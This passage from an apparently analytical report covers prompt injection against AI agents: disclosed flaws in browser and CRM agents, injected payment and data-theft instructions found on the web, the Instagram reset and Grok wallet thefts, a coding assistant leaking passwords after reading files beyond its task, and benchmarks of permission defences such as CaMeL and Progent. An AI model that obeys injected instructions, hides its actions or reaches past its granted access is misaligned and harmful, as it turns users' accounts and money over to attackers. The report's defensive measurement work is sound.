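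This flaw was in the extension, and attackers could exploit it whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Training a model to resist injected instructions would not have helped, and the attack success rates in Anthropic's system cards don't cover this flaw.

Vendors took very different amounts of time to fix the flaws disclosed in 2026. The last row of the table comes from SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which covers Zenity's August research.

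| Product | Channel | Permission misused | Reported to the vendor | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | A link that an employee clicks | The employee's access to connected services | 4 June | 8 June |
| Agentforce | A public enquiry form | Querying customer records | June | 18 August |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | Reading Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | 21 May | Not by 14 July |
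| ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome | Emails and posts on X | Acting in logged-in accounts, for example to buy from Amazon | Late 2025 and early 2026 | Not by early August |

The type of fault may explain part of the difference. A link that creates an agent without confirmation is an ordinary software bug with a definite fix, but nobody has one for a model that acts on a hostile email. That can't explain all of it, though, because Manifold says one line of code would have stopped the attack on Claude for Chrome.

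The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers the Claude for Chrome flaw and three other pieces of research from July. In one, a single email led an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory in more than half of cases, without warning the user. In another, researchers at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 altering an open model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole.

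PromptArmor found that 931 of 2,517 connectors, the components that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that can. No attacker was involved, but a user who had approved the original connector could end up with an agent able to do much more.

Neither Zenity's account of Agentforce nor Manifold's account of Claude for Chrome reports that anyone used the flaw it describes against a customer. There may have been no such attacks, but an outside researcher would have trouble finding out because the vendor and its customers hold the logs.

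### Attempts on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for hostile instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Simple searches mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so Google looked for known phrasings, had its Gemini model classify the results, and had people check them.

The number of detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000.

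The attempts were mostly crude, and many weren't malicious. Those came from site owners who wanted chatbots to change their tone, promote a business or stay away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, which looked much less sophisticated than the attacks in published research. Some other instructions told agents to delete a user's files but seemed unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

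This search could easily miss a capable attacker. The archive leaves out most social media, all email, and everything behind a login. Searching for known phrasings is also more likely to find amateurs, since a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid those phrasings.

Other companies have found live examples too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report that the security firm Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, had described injections on live websites in *Fooling AI Agents* in March.

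Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* analyses two campaigns in detail. In one, a fake software documentation site contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler, which sells security software, built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it on the site with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other campaign used a copy of a cryptocurrency site and tried to pass it off to agents as genuine. It fooled one model that saw only the copy and another that saw it alongside other web sources, but none that also saw the real site.

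Zscaler ran the payment test in a sandbox with no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The site also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler identified no real agent that had paid, yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses".

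Some criminals expect a market for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums advertise tools for generating hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It also hasn't seen regular or large-scale use of the hidden-text emails that one of the tools produces.

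### Confirmed losses

Attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant, which helped people recover their Instagram accounts, to reset accounts belonging to others. They didn't need to hide any instructions. The system sent the reset links to email addresses the attackers controlled. The attackers could then take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication and read its private messages.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek describes them as "potentially affected", so fewer accounts may have been taken over. Attackers reportedly sold some well-known accounts, and the affected accounts included the Obama White House's.

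Meta denies that the assistant was at fault. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes the company's explanation that the tool "worked properly" and that a separate code path, because of a bug, did not compare the email address with the one on file. Even if so, the assistant was a confused deputy, because it used Meta's authority for people who had no right to the accounts. The case supports enforcing permissions outside the model, but also shows that the enforcing code can be wrong. Meta has since disabled the assistant and removed the code path that let it reset accounts.

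The cryptocurrency theft took place on 4 May. Bankr, a trading service, had automatically created a wallet for xAI's chatbot, Grok, which controlled the wallet by posting on X. As BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains, an outsider first expanded the agent's permissions by sending the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a public reply to get Grok to authorise a payment.

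The attacker took about $150,000 in tokens, although one of the two news reports that the AI Incident Database lists for the case gives the figure as $200,000. Bankr says about 80% was returned, which would leave a loss of about $30,000.

### A leak without an attacker

An agent can expose secrets during routine work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* on 22 November that an AI coding assistant had exposed live passwords during a code review. The assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it read settings across the whole computer. The technology news site TechRadar published the story and tagged it with the name of NordLayer AI Scout, a network security company's product. The tag suggests that the case came from a commercial source, but doesn't establish that it did.

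Once a password enters an agent's context, it normally goes to whichever company runs the model, and it may remain in logs. The owner should change it, but this exposure is much less serious than a criminal having the password. The assistant's admission that it leaked secrets is weak evidence by itself, since a model can give a fluent but wrong account of its own actions. A log of the files it read and where it sent them would be stronger evidence.

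A sandbox or narrower file permissions would have kept the assistant away from most of those settings. Accidental leaks like this can happen even when nobody has a reason to attack, so they are likely to become more common as more people use coding agents, unless the agents become more careful or have less access.

### Why there are so few known victims

One explanation is that attacks on agents are difficult or aren't yet profitable. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google points out that these attacks used to be hard to carry out and hijacked systems often failed to complete the malicious task. Both companies expect this to change as agents become more capable and more common.

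The Instagram case fits this explanation. The attack was easy and the accounts were valuable, and criminals used the attack widely and shared videos of how it worked. If criminals had known an equally easy way to make money from mail assistants, they would probably have used that too, and some victims would have complained.

The other explanation is that victims don't notice, or don't tell anyone. Both confirmed losses were hard to miss, because people lost control of their accounts in one and tokens left a wallet on a public ledger in the other. A copied inbox is harder to notice because the original stays in place. The attack on Agentforce would have run during normal work, with nothing for the user to click. In Gray Swan's competition, thousands of attacks succeeded, most of them under rules that required the agent to hide what it had done.

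Even Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram attacks, according to the dates in its notice. A small company whose customer list leaked through an agent might never find out, or might blame a stolen password. Laws like Maine's also concern personal information, so a company whose agent leaked only deal sizes might not have to report it.

The first explanation is more convincing for stolen money and accounts, because those victims have good reason to complain. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way for quietly copied data, because the known flaws would have allowed such theft and hardly anyone outside the vendors and their customers could have seen it.

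### What incident reports could settle

Vendors could help most by searching their logs whenever they fix a flaw, and publishing how far back they looked and whether anyone had exploited it. If Salesforce searched a year of complete logs and found no misuse of Agentforce, that would be good evidence that attackers had not tried or had failed. If several vendors found thefts that their customers had missed, it would be much more likely that other thefts had also gone unnoticed. The logs would have to record what the agent read before each tool call.

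Reports should also cover failed attempts. Many attempts with few successes would mean that attacks are hard, while very few attempts would suggest that criminals see no profit in attacking. The difference matters because better models help in the first case, but in the second, attacks could increase as soon as agents control more money.

With two separate sources of reports, investigators could also estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If victims report $n_1$ incidents, vendors' log searches find $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

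$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose victims report 30 thefts and vendors find 40. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of thefts on both lists gives an estimate of the total. If 24 thefts are on both lists, the estimate is 50, and the lists together already contain 46 of them. If only two are on both, the estimate is 600, and the lists contain 68. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a theft more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous thefts would tend to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

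Measuring the harm from deployed agents requires records that separate demonstrations from losses and identify the cases that involved agents. Meta's entry in Maine's breach records classifies the breach as "Other", and the only sign that AI was involved is the file name of an attached letter. Anyone counting such cases would have to go through the attachments one by one.

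## How much usefulness do strict permissions cost?

How much usefulness an agent loses under strict permissions depends mostly on what people ask it to do. If the user states what they want, software can compare each tool call with the request, allow the calls that match and block the rest. But if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email or a web page, the software has nothing to compare the calls with. It must then either block useful work or let whoever wrote the text decide what the agent does.

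Supporters and critics of strict permissions can both cite sound figures because they have measured different tasks. CaMeL completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent when run with one strong model, but it completed none on a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

### What the request leaves open

Ma and colleagues sorted AutoDojo's user tasks by hand into three kinds:

| What the request states | Example | What a check can compare |
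| --- | --- | --- |
| The action and its details | Change my address to 1234 Maple Street | The tool and its arguments with the user's own words |
| The action, but not every detail | Pay the bill in a named file | The tool with the request, and the payee with that file |
| Neither | Do everything on my to-do list at a web address | Almost nothing |

The request to book a budget meeting with Priya specifies the action and the guest, but the agent has to find the time in the calendar or in Priya's message about Tuesday afternoon. If the request is "Deal with my mail", the agent also has to decide what action to take.

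Attacks succeed more often when the request leaves more open. These are the rates for AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on agents without any defence, in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings:

| Model | Action and details stated | Details left to the content | Action left to the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 36.6% | 62.5% |
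| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 11.0% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

The last column is based on only four user tasks, one of which just asks the agent to read a web page. The mix of tasks also differs between settings, since travel has no tasks that leave the action open and Slack has none that state everything. Ma and colleagues found a less clear pattern on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 12 tasks that leave the action open. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 65.5% of the time when requests left the details open and 52.6% when they left the action open, compared with 23.6% for fully stated requests.

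Progent and DRIFT mostly kept attack success low even when the user didn't specify what action to take. Ma and colleagues explain that, for many such requests, these systems permit only tools that read data. This restriction makes the agent hard to misuse, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out the tasks on a to-do list.

### Costs on AgentDojo's tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, describes its loss of utility as "comparatively modest". Shi and colleagues reported that Progent maintained utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in a setting that approved every new permission automatically.

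Ma and colleagues measured a much higher cost for CaMeL. The table gives the share of 57 AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% |
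| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% |

CaMeL lost between 25 and 51 percentage points. Ma and colleagues report that Progent lost up to 7 points, which is right for the three models in their main text, but it lost over 10 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Each task is worth 1.75 points, so Progent's smaller losses amount to two or three tasks. The researchers did not repeat their runs, so those losses could be partly due to chance, but CaMeL's are too large for chance to explain.

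Part of CaMeL's loss probably comes from the models. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program for the whole task before seeing any data, and o3 is likely to be better at this than GPT-4o-mini. The kind of task also seems to matter. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL did not reduce task completion in the travel setting, where 13 of the 20 requests are fully specified. In the Slack setting, where none are, completion fell from 95.2% to 23.8%. With GPT-5.4-mini, completion did not fall in travel but fell from 95.2% to 42.9% in Slack.

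### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo favors systems that plan ahead. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from a named file doesn't know the payee until it reads the file, but the two steps, reading the file and sending the money, are predictable. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to revise its plan as it works. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such revision, covering shopping, code repositories and daily life. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

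Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For instance, when the agent tries to pay more than $500, a bank may email a one-time code and tell the agent to verify the account. The user never mentioned email, but the agent has to open the message and use the code to finish the payment.

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
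| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, almost inevitably, because it fixes its plan at the start and every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan. Progent can change its policy, but it struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its errors built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. Two of the three filters tested, Protect AI's and PIGuard, also blocked most of the work because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. Protect AI's never let an agent complete more than one of the 60 tasks, even without an attack. The third, Meta's PromptGuard 2, let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete 70% of tasks without an attack but only 41% under attack, because it discards a tool's whole output when it detects an injection. *AgentDyn*'s lead author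 also designed PIGuard and DRIFT, neither of which performed well.

Li, Wen and colleagues chose the tasks to be hard in this way, so the scores don't show how often real users make such requests. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. A strict system might complete many more tasks if the user were available to answer questions.

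In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues identified the same neglect across the field. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences they covered, all published by October 2025, can't support tasks in which the user has authorised the agent to act on what it reads. They also reported that none of the five main benchmarks includes such tasks. This is slightly overstated, since AgentDojo does include the to-do lists, but they are rare enough that a defence can fail all of them and still score well.

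Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. With one of them, Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but it gave little protection when an attacker supplied a false fact. For example, if a user tells an agent to make one booking in good weather and another in bad, a forged forecast leads to the wrong booking, which the policy still allows. Blocking more calls would not fix this, because the user authorised both bookings.

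Other work suggests the loss of usefulness depends on how a system enforces its rules. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to agents that work through a shell and found that the adapted version removed 64% to 75% of their utility on three of four models, without a measurable gain in security. A control modelled on CaMeL removed less utility and was no more protective. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations, so the original systems might do better.

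Argus, the kernel monitor, reduced usefulness by an average of only 0.7 points across four models. Kashyap and colleagues attribute this small loss to letting the agent continue after a refusal. But Argus also gave weaker protection, letting many attacks through. Defenses other than permissions can reduce usefulness too. *RAISED* reports that models trained to resist injection can leave tasks unfinished when the tasks require guidance from a tool's output.

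### Time and tokens

Narisetty and colleagues cite a finding that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a rival defence for small models, measured an average of 28,000 tokens per run without a defence, 63,400 with Progent and 93,700 with CaMeL.

Low token use or a short running time can be misleading, because an agent that gives up early uses fewer tokens and finishes sooner. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Progent took 21% less time than the undefended agent, mainly because it refused so much. Task Shield, which has a second model check each action, took more than three times as long as the undefended agent. Tokens per completed task is a fairer measure. CaMeL used about 345,000 tokens per task completed under attack and Progent about 156,000, based on *CapLite*'s figures.

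In that test, Progent completed more tasks under attack than CapLite (40.6% versus about 29%), but 676 attacks succeeded against Progent and none against CapLite. CaMeL completed slightly fewer tasks than CapLite, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it.

### Forbidding open-ended tasks or accepting the risk

Some researchers argue that an agent with sensitive access should never take instructions from outside content. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes this principle from the defence AIRGuard: "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". On this view, AgentDyn's low scores partly reflect the system working as intended, because a user who lets a web page choose the agent's actions gives the page's author the agent's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues add that a defence which fails more often under repeated attack "reduces incidents; it does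 not bound them". The user can usually still get the work done, for example by reading a to-do list and telling the agent which items to carry out.

However, the principle is hard to apply consistently. AIRGuard itself lets a coding agent install the packages that a project's files call for, even though outside content prompts that side effect. Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, point out that an agent logging in to a website has to follow the site's own procedure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that retrieving material has little value if it can't influence the answer.

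Those who would accept a measured risk can cite the undefended results in *AgentDyn*. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 0.87% of the time without a defence and 0.19% with Progent, so Progent gave up 55 points of utility to prevent less than one point of attacks. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what an attack costs. Let $u$ be the utility that a strict system loses, $v$ the value of a completed task, $h$ the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, $a$ the reduction in attack success, and $L$ the loss from a successful attack. The strict system is worth having if

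$$h\,a\,L > u\,v.$$

Suppose a completed task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 meets an attack:

| Case | Utility lost | Reduction in attack success | Loss per attack that would justify Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AgentDyn's standard attack | 55 points | 0.68 points | About $400,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn's standard attack | 40 points | 39.7 points | About $5,000 |
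| A model that a determined attacker beats 97% of the time, if Progent stopped every attack | 55 points | 97 points | About $2,800 |

The first row supports accepting the risk for almost any personal assistant, but it is based on attacks that Li, Wen and colleagues call relatively weak against the latest models. Their adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only 3.0%, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reached 96.7% against its successor in a different test. *ActGuard* (2026) also recorded a 51% attack success rate on AgentDyn's tasks for a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with no defence. For an agent that can pay large invoices, the last row is the safer basis for a decision.

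Progent offers a compromise by adjusting permissions during a task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in Alice's email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so Progent requests permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent knows the name, Progent limits posting to that recipient. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the agent would need a new approval to send mail, and the user can refuse it.

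This allows the open-ended task without giving the list's author unlimited power, but it works only if the user reads the requests carefully. The evidence on approval prompts gives little reason to assume that users do. Such requests were rare on AgentDojo but would presumably be much more common on tasks like AgentDyn's, where the agent keeps discovering that it needs another tool.

### Evidence that would decide

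The most useful missing figure is the share of real requests that let the agent choose which action to take. If it is 2%, companies could forbid such requests for agents with sensitive access and few users would mind, but if it is 40%, people would look for ways around the restriction, much as many Claude Code users already bypass permission prompts. Vendors could estimate the share separately for mail, coding and browsing by classifying a sample of requests from consenting users.

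A company could also run a strict monitor on real work without letting it block anything, then have people judge which actions it would have wrongly blocked. This would be cheap and safe, but it would overstate the loss of usefulness for agents that can recover after a refusal, as they did with Argus. A trial in which the monitor could block actions by some users' agents would measure completed tasks, delay and the number of questions people had to answer.

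The tests also need current models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025, and most of the other results come from small or older models. With a better planner, CaMeL might lose far less usefulness on ordinary tasks, although the planner still couldn't plan for an instruction it hasn't read. If CaMeL or FIDES came within a few points of an undefended agent on real workloads, with users available to approve exceptions, there would be little reason to run agents with sensitive access any other way. If they still failed half the tasks, the case for accepting some risk would depend on whether attacks by people who had studied the agent still rarely succeeded.
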